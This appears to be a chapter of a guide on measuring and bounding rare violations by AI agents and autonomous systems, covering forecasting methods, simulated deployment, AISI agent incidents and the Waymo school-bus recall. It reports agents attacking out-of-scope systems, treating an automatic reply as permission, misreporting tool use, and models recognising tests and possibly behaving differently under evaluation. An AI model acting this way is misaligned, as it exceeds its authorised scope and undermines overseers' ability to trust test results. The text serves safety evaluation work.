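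The forecast for the worst prompt was off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. It was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. It was too low, the dangerous direction, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Forecasts of the share of prompts above a threshold were more accurate, typically off by a factor of six or seven, compared with 2,000 or more for the bell curve.

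In a smaller experiment, the team sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the average error fell to a factor of 1.5. Higher rates probably explain part of the drop, since a forecast can't be far too low or too high when the true rate is near 50%.

In the experiment closest to testing an agent, a model chose between two actions under each of 100,000 different developer instructions. One action was bad because it would, for example, gain the model power or avoid a shutdown. When no instruction in the sample had made the model prefer the bad action, the forecast of the highest rate was wrong by 14 percentage points on average. But the model only answered multiple-choice questions, and Jones and colleagues caution that it might behave differently in open-ended tasks.

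A forecast that is off by a factor of 50 cannot support a claim such as "fewer than 1 in 10,000", though it may be good enough to decide whether a release needs more work. The forecast also has no guaranteed confidence level. It is based on ten prompts, and it assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. The second assumption fails if attackers adapt their prompts to the model.

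### Sampling from an unsafe version

Measuring a per-prompt rate of 1 in 10,000 by repeating the prompt takes tens of thousands of answers for each prompt. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. The warehouse robot tests used the same method, with people stepping out from behind a shelf in every run and the result corrected for this afterwards. Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of the model to make harmful answers more common.

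The researchers record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and subtract the safe average from the unsafe one. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it writes makes harmful answers more likely. They then sample answers from this unsafe version and use another model to judge which are harmful. As in the robot's test, they weight each harmful answer, here by the probability that the original model writes it divided by the probability that the unsafe version does.

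Suppose 200 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, with an average weight of 1/4,000. The estimated rate for the original model is

(200 × 1/4,000) / 500 = 1 in 10,000.

Had the testers taken 500 answers from the original model, they would have had only a 5% chance of seeing a harmful one.

As in long simulated runs, each answer's weight is multiplied by a new factor at every step, and over a few hundred words the weights can become so unequal that a single answer determines the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore have the unsafe version write only the opening words and the original model write the rest, so only the opening affects the weight. They also blend the two versions and choose the strength of each adjustment using a tenth of the requests.

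The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain answers per prompt while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates on the order of 1 in 10,000. But their comparison is weak at that rate, because 10,000 plain answers contain only one harmful answer on average, and the team left out prompts whose plain answers contained none. The agreement is more convincing for rates of 1 in 1,000 and above.

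The method can also miss some kinds of violation, much as the robot's testers missed the low sun at the loading door. Testing an unsafe version that refuses less often will reveal harmful answers that the original model usually refuses to give, but it may miss violations caused by mistakes. For example, an agent may delete a protected file because it misread a file name, and weakening its refusals need not make that mistake more common.

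Testers need the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to build the unsafe version, so outsiders usually can't test commercial models this way. Angell and colleagues also tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. They give a formula for longer exchanges, but for an agent that takes 50 steps, it would require multiplying 50 sets of weights.

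One test of the method used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst rate among the other 70%, and the predictions matched well. The split was random, so nearly every question probably had rewordings in both groups. The result therefore shows that the method can predict the worst rate for new wordings of familiar questions, which is easier than predicting it for new questions.

### Models that testers can see only from outside

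*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses subset simulation, which approaches a rare violation through a series of fairly common steps. The method requires only the ability to send prompts and read replies. The robot's testers could change a walking speed slightly and see whether the margin shrank. Sentences have no equivalent number to adjust, so Eshra and colleagues draw 200 random numbers and use the vocabulary of a small open model to convert them into a string of 40 tokens, which are words or parts of words. They can then alter the prompt by adjusting the numbers.

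The team looked for replies longer than 20,000 tokens, which waste computing time. They repeatedly kept the 10% of prompts with the longest replies and varied those. They estimated a rate of about 1 in 3,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, from 3,700 runs, and 1.3% for GPT-5.4, from 1,900 runs. They also report that as few as 200 runs can be enough, but this applies only if at least 10% of the prompts cause the behaviour, and plain sampling works well in that case.

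Almost no users write random strings of tokens, so these rates are weak evidence of how models behave in real use. When Eshra and colleagues replaced the small model that generated the prompts, the rate for one NVIDIA model fell from 55% to 0.9%. They therefore describe their rates as controlled measurements for comparing models.

Subset simulation is also hard to apply to prohibitions because it needs a graded score. Reply length provides one, since a reply passes 5,000 and 15,000 tokens on the way to 20,000, but an agent either deletes a protected file or doesn't. Testers would have to invent intermediate stages, such as opening the folder or preparing the command, and the method would miss any violation that skipped them.

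### Replaying real conversations

To estimate how often a model will misbehave in real use, testers need prompts from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, removes identifying information and cuts each conversation off just before one of the model's replies. The new model writes that reply, and a third model checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of replies that show each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast. After the release, the team applies the same checks to real conversations and compares the results.

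*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) tested simulated deployment on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.5. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was close to chance, at 54%, in the cases where the two methods could be compared, while the simulation was right in 92% of them.

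A forecast that took far less computation did about as well overall, though. For GPT-5.4, the team compared the simulation with the assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It did better on the behaviours whose rates really changed, which developers most need to know about, and was closer for eight of those 11.

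The worst forecast was for what the team calls calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic in a web browser but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors arose because the test environment differed from the real service. If the team had reproduced the service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

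The method measures rare behaviours poorly because it uses plain sampling. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a service with a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit could occur almost 5,000 times daily. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a new, more capable model.

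Agents are harder to replay because the files and websites they used may have changed since, and an untested agent with access to live systems could commit the violation that the testers want to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. They gave this model the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to identify the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

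Outside testers can use public conversations instead. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data. The researchers validated this only for chat, so it may not work for agents.

### Agents that went beyond their task

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security exercise 122 times with agents based on seven models. Each agent had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs (8%), the agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

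Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for prohibited actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took no such actions in a combined 44 runs. Even if all 44 had been runs of a single model, they would only have supported an upper bound of 6.6% on its rate of prohibited actions.

These figures come from unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a configuration error also made it appear to the agent that the task could not be solved within the rules. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

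The runs were also not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. So the ten runs are weaker evidence about the rate than ten separate incidents would be.

If all 122 runs had been independent and free of violations, the upper bound on the violation rate would still have been 2.4%, or 24 violations per 1,000 uses. That bound would have applied only to that mixture of seven models. For GPT-5.6 Sol alone, 35 clean runs would have given a bound of 8.2%.

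AISI might easily have recorded these runs as clean, because the exercise had no monitor for such actions. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and investigated. Checking only whether the agent had solved the challenge would have missed all ten violations. AISI is now reviewing its earlier tests for similar behaviour.

On 28 September, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of its runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The filters were off again, but the models could not reach any live system. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems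 were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The prohibition should therefore specify who can grant an exception and in what words.

In OpenAI's own test, the two models ranked in the opposite order. OpenAI gave each model a difficult or impossible task and checked whether it went beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Both sets of results may be correct, because the tasks differed and AISI counted only completed attacks. OpenAI designed its test after an incident in July in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and training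 may have improved Astra mainly in situations of that kind. Astra's 0% result in OpenAI's test doesn't invalidate the violations that AISI found.

AISI later ran a harder exercise without internet access, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Astra and its successor completed all 23 uninterrupted runs. These runs measure what the models can do, but not whether an agent would misuse internet access, since it had none.

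### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car on a test track, a language model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently. AISI considers this the main limitation of its September results, according to Help Net Security.

Tests often contain obvious clues that they are tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution" seem to have made many of the tests recognizable.

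A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, so the team also searched the model's written reasoning. The model explicitly stated that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs that tested for misbehaviour, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about supervision or grading in 62% to 76% of these test runs and in 0.12% of real conversations.

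Some evidence suggests that reasoning about tests or supervision changes what models do. Such reasoning was judged to have affected the model's decisions more often in the conventional tests than in the simulated deployments. That judgement assumes that the written reasoning reflects what caused the decision. A more direct experiment would run the same task with and without a clue that it is a test and compare the violation rates.

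An agent that recognises a test may obey the rules because it expects somebody to check, or break them because it thinks the victims are imaginary. A violation in a recognisable test may therefore overstate the danger, but the more serious problem is that a clean result may understate it. AISI can't be certain when the agents in its July exercise understood that their actions were real.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 clean runs, but recognises 99% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other ten runs are evidence of how it behaves when it believes a task is real, so the upper bound on its rate of prohibited actions in such tasks is 26% instead of 0.3%. If it recognises every test, the clean runs give no bound for those tasks. Testers can't solve this by discarding the runs in which the agent mentions a test, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

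Realistic environments remove many of the clues that a run is a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. If an agent recognises 51 of 1,000 clean runs as tests, excluding them barely changes the worst-case bound. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the company acknowledges that test recognition limits what its results on Astra's behaviour can show. A more capable model may notice flaws in a simulation that an older model acting as judge missed.

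Realism doesn't make violations more likely to show up, either. Most ordinary conversations give an agent little opportunity to do anything seriously wrong, so faithful replays of them do too. Tests that create the opportunity, by giving the agent an impossible task and access to an unguarded system, tend to look staged.

Testers can compromise by changing one detail in real tasks, such as giving the agent a permission it doesn't need. They should then ask the model which of the altered tasks it thinks are tests. If it flags 40% of 1,000 tasks and all the runs are clean, the worst-case bound counts only the 600 unflagged runs and is 3/600, or 0.5%. This assumes that the model classifies tasks the same way during a run as it does when asked. The bound also applies only to the altered tasks. Testers would need to know how often similar opportunities for the prohibited action arise in real use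 to convert it into a rate for real use.

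## Keeping the evidence valid: simulation, software changes and real use

A warehouse robot can pass a well-designed test and still break the 2 m rule on its first day in use. Its brakes may have been better in the simulator than they really are, the developers may have updated its software since the test, or its owner may have moved it to a busier building. In each case, the test result is still correct for the robot and warehouse that were tested, but the robot or warehouse in use is different.

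### Matching simulated and physical runs

To check a simulator, testers stage some runs with the real robot and record how the person walked, how fast the robot was travelling and what the floor was like. They then use those values to reproduce each run in simulation. Any remaining difference between the real and simulated runs comes from chance or from an error in the simulator.

Suppose the simulated robot travels at 1 m/s, takes 0.3 seconds to react and needs another 0.5 seconds to brake, as in the earlier examples. Four matched runs give these margins:

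| Run | Floor | Distance at which the person appears | Walking speed | Simulated margin | Real margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | 4.0 m | 1.0 m/s | +0.65 m | +0.62 m |
| 2 | Dry | 3.5 m | 1.5 m/s | −0.25 m | −0.29 m |
| 3 | Wet | 5.0 m | 1.0 m/s | +1.65 m | +0.90 m |
| 4 | Wet | 4.0 m | 1.0 m/s | +0.65 m | −0.10 m |

The simulated and real verdicts differ only in run 4. Without that run, testers who compared only verdicts would conclude that the simulator was accurate, although it overestimated the margin by 0.75 m in run 3 too. They should therefore compare margins, and repeat each physical run several times to see how much the real margin varies by chance. A gap of 3 cm between the simulated and real margins may be due to chance, but a gap of 75 cm on every wet floor means that the model is wrong.

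The testers then have to find out why. Their recordings show that the robot began to brake at the same moment in both versions of run 4, so its perception did not cause the difference. But the real robot took a second to stop on the wet floor. The engineers measure its braking on wet floors separately, correct the model and repeat the comparison with new runs. If they adjusted the friction until these four runs matched, they might hide another cause, such as worn tyres, and the simulator would be wrong elsewhere. They also have to repeat every earlier simulated run on a wet floor, because the faulty model produced the verdicts on those runs.

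The matched runs must include some that the simulated robot passed. If they all come from violations that a search found in the simulator, they can expose false alarms but not the more dangerous error, in which the robot passes in the simulator and commits a violation in reality.

A huge number of simulated runs can't make up for a small number of matched ones, because

real violation rate ≤ simulated violation rate + share of runs that are clean only in the simulator.

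After a million clean simulated runs, the first term on the right is below 3 in a million. If the testers have also done 40 matched runs, sampled from the usage distribution, and the verdicts always agreed, the second term could still be as high as 7%. They can use the margins to argue for a much lower figure, for instance if the simulator is never more than 10 cm too generous and the robot nearly always has 50 cm to spare. But this assumes that the simulator is as accurate in rare conditions as it was in the 40 matched runs, and testers who never tried wet floors would have made the same assumption.

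For a language-model agent, developers can often make this comparison only after release, as OpenAI did with its simulated conversations.

### What an update does to old clean runs

After an update, the cautious approach is to count none of the old runs as evidence, but developers who release an update every month can't repeat 30,000 runs each time.

Replay lets testers keep some of their old results after a software change. They feed the sensor recordings from the old runs into the new software and compare its commands with the original ones. If all the commands are identical, the robot would have moved the same way and the people around it would have encountered the same behavior, so the old result stands. If a command differs at any moment, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the robot would have seen, and the testers have to repeat that run in a simulator or on a real floor.

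Suppose the commands are identical in 29,100 of 30,000 clean runs and differ in 900. The testers must count those 900 as possible violations until they repeat them, which raises the upper bound on the violation rate to about 3.2%. If all 900 are clean when repeated, the bound returns to 1 in 10,000. This saves 97% of the work, provided that the software always gives the same output for the same input and that the simulator is accurate for the repeated runs.

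Replay saves almost no retesting after developers retrain a learned component, since nearly all its outputs change slightly. Testers could ignore differences below some limit, but small differences can add up over a run. A language model may also give a different answer to the same input without any update.

### Testing a repair

When a test finds a fault, developers usually repair the software and run the same test again. If the test passes, they know only that the repair works in that one case, which they already knew about when they wrote the repair.

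If the robot fails to see people at the loading door when the sun is low, the developers may correct the camera's exposure for the sun's angle in the failed run, but the robot may still miss people when the sun is two degrees lower. The repair may also do harm elsewhere, for example by making the robot stop at every reflection and block an emergency exit. People at the loading door may also be at risk for a reason unrelated to the sun.

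A better test is to run both the old and the new software on fresh variations of the failure. If the old version fails in 60 of 200 variations and the new one in none, the repair has clearly had an effect, and the new version's violation rate in such conditions is below about 1.5%. If the old version passes nearly all of them too, the variations don't trigger the fault and provide little evidence about the repair. The testers still have to repeat their ordinary tests to look for side effects.

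A violation also remains part of the evidence after developers repair the fault that caused it. One violation in 30,000 runs supports a bound of about 1 in 6,300. Deleting the violation would lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, but would ignore what it implies about types of violation nobody has seen yet. When one type has been seen exactly once in 30,000 runs, the Good–Turing estimate is that unseen types still occur in about one run in 30,000. As long as the repair has made nothing worse, the testers can keep the bound of 1 in 6,300, but they need new runs to improve on it.

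### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. All 50 states and the District of Columbia require drivers to stop for school buses that are picking up or dropping off children (Education Week, 2026). In Texas, a driver who approaches a stopped school bus with its signals on must stop and remain stopped. The prohibition is unusually easy to state: the car must not pass a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm, a stop sign that folds out from the side of the bus, is extended.

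On 20 August 2025 Waymo issued a new version of its driving software, which most of its driverless cars were using by mid-September. Waymo describes what went wrong in its filing to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars already had a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new version changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the way.

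The feature that moved the car was old, and it misbehaved because it received different predictions. Engineers who repeat only the tests of the part they changed can easily miss this kind of fault. They have to check how the new outputs affect every part that uses them.

Waymo's earlier mileage did not guarantee that its August release would be safe. The company's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, before that release, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that experience with other software versions is a questionable basis for predicting the safety of the current one.

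On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It stopped at first, then drove round the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

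The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its own recordings. No bus driver there had reported a Waymo car, but the district's police found 20 violations since the start of the school year, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The police could find these violations because the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses the year before.

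By then Waymo was investigating a rise in such events, and its engineers found the cause in October. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault, the last on 14 November. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes the company as believing that the updates "meaningfully improved performance", which is a weaker claim than saying the violations had stopped.

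### Violations after the fix

According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026), the district reported five more violations after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the updates were in place. Some cars did not receive the updates until 17 November, so these violations do not prove that the updates failed. To determine that, testers would need to know which software version each car was running at the time.

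In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. The district's transport director told Ekbatani that another two or three violations happened afterwards.

The session was too short to show that the fault was gone. If the cars met a bus 80 times, and unrepaired cars commit a violation in one encounter out of 500, unrepaired cars would have an 85% chance of completing the session without a violation. Waymo seems to have intended the session mainly to collect data on the buses' light patterns.

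The best-documented later incident happened in Austin on the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate, described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

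The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

This violation had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. The car stopped correctly, then drove on after a remote operator gave it the wrong answer, which counts as a violation if the system includes its remote operators. The November fix could have worked as intended and still not prevented this. Testers can check for this weakness by injecting a wrong "No" and seeing whether the car drives on even though its cameras show the flashing lights.

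The August release may not be the only cause. Waymo said that the car in Atlanta could not see the bus's lights or stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. Koopman objects that many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed, whereas the recall describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then moved off. Education Week reports that Atlanta schools have counted nine violations since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August release, the release can't have caused them.

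The NTSB is also reviewing an incident on 25 March 2026, when another Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Austin, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

### Waymo's answer and the question it addresses

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied in January in a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. He said that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses across the country every week and are continuously improving. He also said that the events in question involved no collisions and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He added that Waymo was still working with the Austin district, and he praised the district for reducing violations by human drivers,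 which had exceeded 10,000 a year.

All of this may be true. Human drivers still pass Austin's school buses illegally about 7,000 times a year, and on 12 January five other vehicles did so within moments of the Waymo car. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), puts the cars' overall crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, although it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

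But these only address whether the cars do better than a human benchmark. The law forbids every driver to pass the bus, however often other drivers do it. Suppose human drivers pass illegally in one encounter out of 100 and Waymo's cars in one out of 500. Waymo's violation rate would be a fifth of the human rate, but with 5,000 encounters a week, its cars would still commit ten violations.

The absence of collisions is weaker evidence than it sounds. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, none of which led to a collision. If the violations were independent, this rules out only a collision risk above about 12% per violation, and that limit is far too high to reassure a parent.

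Even the threshold claim is hard to check without a violation rate per encounter for both Waymo cars and human drivers. Koopman roughly compares violations per vehicle instead, and gets 12% for Waymo in Austin (24 violations for about 200 cars) and about 1% for human drivers. This probably exaggerates the difference, because a taxi on the road all day meets more school buses than a private car.

NHTSA opened a further investigation on 6 November 2026, a recall query (RQ26006) to check whether the recall remedy was adequate. NHTSA says that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo completed the fix on 17 November 2025, and that it wants to find the causes. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school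 bus safety violations* that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

NHTSA had not closed its query by early December 2026, and a query alone is not a finding. The NTSB had not announced a probable cause either. The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the 36 school weeks after it, 60% would come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by nearly two-thirds. Those 30 incidents would still disprove any claim that the updated cars never pass a stopped bus.

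### What to record after release

The case shows how much depends on records that someone must set up in advance. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* of December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for most of the following items.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every encounter with a stopped bus, including those that went well | A violation rate per encounter |
| The software version at each incident | Separating violations before and after a repair |
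| Questions to remote assistants and their answers | Telling a human error from a software fault |
| Video from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after | A second opinion on the verdict and the cause |
| Time, place and whether the car was within its operating domain | Spotting use outside the tested conditions |
| How the company learned of the incident | Estimating how many incidents nobody noticed |

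A period without citations is hard to interpret unless the number of encounters is known. If the updated cars met 6,000 stopped buses after March and bus cameras would have caught any violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is 1 in 2,000. If schools were closed for much of that time and the cars met only 300, the bound is 1 in 100. In districts without bus cameras, the police may never hear of a violation, so a lack of citations there is very weak evidence that the cars are complying.

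The violations and encounters also have to come from the same place. The Austin district's 24 violations are from one city, but Waymo's thousands of weekly encounters are from the whole country. Dividing the violations by those encounters would make the violation rate look much too low.

The count of encounters with school buses can't come from the car alone, because a car that doesn't recognise a bus will record neither the encounter nor any violation. Koopman mentions that Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. A company could use such data to work out when its cars were near a stopped bus, even if their cameras didn't detect it.

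Comparing two independent sources also gives an estimate of how many violations both missed. Suppose the bus cameras find 20 violations, the company's own monitoring finds 15 in the same encounters, and 12 are on both lists. The company found 12 of the cameras' 20, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all violations, there were 15/0.6 = 25 in total. The two lists contain 23 different violations, so about two are missing from both. The true number is higher if the same conditions, such as heavy rain, cause both methods to miss violations.

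Monitoring can also show that use has changed. The warehouse testers saw a person approach in 3,000 of 30,000 clean runs, which gave a bound of 1 in 1,000 per encounter. If logs from the new building show an encounter in a quarter of all runs, the bound per run rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,000, provided the encounters are similar. If people there ride scooters and nobody tested the robot with scooters, the old runs can't provide a bound for those encounters.

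The makers then have to test the new condition or keep the system away from it. Waymo has kept its cars away in other cases. NHTSA reports that when Waymo's cars drove into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a repair. In November 2026 a Californian regulator barred its cars from the state's freeways after several entered active construction zones, and Waymo halted freeway driving across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

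The Austin district asked for a similar restriction in November 2025. It wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon on school days, but Waymo declined. Koopman argues that stopped school buses should have been outside the cars' operating domain until the company could show it had solved the problem. If Waymo is right that human drivers commit more violations than its cars do, the restriction could have led to more violations, because some of its passengers would have travelled in cars with human drivers instead. Nobody outside the company can test that argument without the violation rate per encounter with a stopped bus.

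## Planning the work: stages, people, equipment and stopping rules

Testers have to make most test-plan decisions before the first run. If they choose a bound after seeing the results, they can pick one that the system happens to meet. If they find halfway through that they have no test track or no reviewers, they will probably settle for the tests they can still do.

### From prohibitions to a plan

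The team starts by ranking the prohibitions by severity, because it can't afford the strongest evidence for all of them. It then chooses a claim and a bound for each one, and the methods that can support them. For the warehouse robot, the plan might begin like this:

| Prohibition | Violations must occur in | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Touching a person while moving | Fewer than one run in a million | Run-time guard, proof of the braking logic, fault injection, tests with dummies |
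| Coming within 2 m of a person while moving | Fewer than one run in 1,000 in each of 200 scenario classes | Simulation, a search for small margins, matched physical runs |
| Blocking an emergency exit for more than a minute | Fewer than one run in 100 | Simulation |

A scenario class is a group of similar scenarios, such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf onto a wet floor.

The team should rank violations by seriousness before it has any results, because a violation that everyone considered serious in March may look minor in September if the release is due in October. The Department of Defense also advises involving testers while engineers are still writing the requirements, so that the testers can point out any that are incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test.

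### Cheap tests first

According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, methods can cover huge numbers of situations only by simplifying, while the most accurate tests are slow, expensive and few. The guidebook therefore recommends working in cycles. The team runs many cheap tests on one component, such as the camera and the software that detects people. It then uses the results to decide where to run a few accurate tests, skipping situations where it already knows the component will fail or easily succeed.

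If the more accurate tests give different results from the less accurate ones, the model behind the less accurate tests is usually wrong, and the team has to correct it and repeat them. Otherwise the team adds more components or conditions and begins another cycle, until it is testing the whole robot in realistic work. The tests become more accurate as the work proceeds. The team might start with simulations that run faster than real time, then run the software on the robot's own computer to find decisions that come too late. It might then test a real robot among simulated people, then on a closed track, and finally in a working warehouse.

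Suppose 100,000 crude simulated runs show that the robot always keeps the 2 m rule when a person appears at least 4 m ahead, and always breaks it when the person appears less than 2.5 m ahead. Following the guidebook's advice, the team would do its physical runs with the person appearing between 2.5 m and 4 m ahead.

If the team had followed that advice too strictly, it could have missed the earlier wet-floor run, in which the real robot broke the rule even though the simulated one had 65 cm to spare. The team should keep some of its physical runs, perhaps a fifth, for situations that the robot passed easily in simulation.

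### A budget for 200 scenario classes

The team needs 2,995 runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the violation rate in one class is below 1 in 1,000. To show this for each of 200 classes, it needs 599,000 such runs.

The 95% applies to each class separately. Suppose the robot's true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 in 20 of the classes. Each of these has a 5% chance of passing anyway, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of them does. If the team wants 95% confidence that all 200 bounds hold together, it can divide the 5% equally among the classes. The number of clean runs for each class is then

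n = ln(0.05/200) / ln(1 − 1/1,000) = 8,290,

or about 1.66 million in total. The table adds some plausible costs.

| Item | Each bound separately | All 200 bounds together |
|---|---|---|
| Clean runs | 599,000 | 1,658,000 |
| Machine time at 30 seconds per run | About 5,000 hours | About 13,800 hours |
| False alarms in 1% of runs | 5,990 | 16,580 |
| Review at six minutes per alarm | 599 hours | 1,658 hours |
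| Work on 400 physical runs of 15 minutes with a crew of three | 300 hours | 300 hours |

A hundred computers would finish the smaller set of runs in about two days and the larger one in under six. One person working 40 hours a week would need 15 weeks to review the alarms from the smaller set and 41 weeks for the larger. Halving the number of false alarms would therefore save far more time than doubling the number of computers.

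Some of these figures are optimistic. If the detector and reviewers together catch only 88% of violations, as in the earlier example, the team needs about 681,000 runs instead of 599,000. The simulator may also be slower than the team hopes, because the Department of Defense warns that some decision software works properly only in real time. If each run represents five minutes of the robot's work and the team can't speed it up, 599,000 runs take about 50,000 machine hours.

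The budget also assumes that no violations occur, which is unrealistic even for a good robot. If the true rate in every class is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, the team should expect about 60 violations across about 52 classes. The rate would have to be about 1 in 12 million for a 95% chance of seeing none.

The team could plan for this by allowing some violations in each class. It would have to allow six violations per class and complete about 11,800 runs in each, or 2.4 million in total, to give the robot with a rate of 1 in 10,000 a 95% chance of passing in all 200 classes. Allowing six violations might be acceptable if the violation is a gap of 1.9 m, but few people would sign a plan that allowed six collisions.

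Alternatively, the developers can repair the software after a violation. Retesting the 52 failed classes takes about 156,000 runs, but this is enough only if the results from the other 148 classes still apply to the repaired software. If they don't, the team has to repeat all 599,000 runs, and it may have to do the same after each release. With monthly releases, that would keep about four reviewers busy all year.

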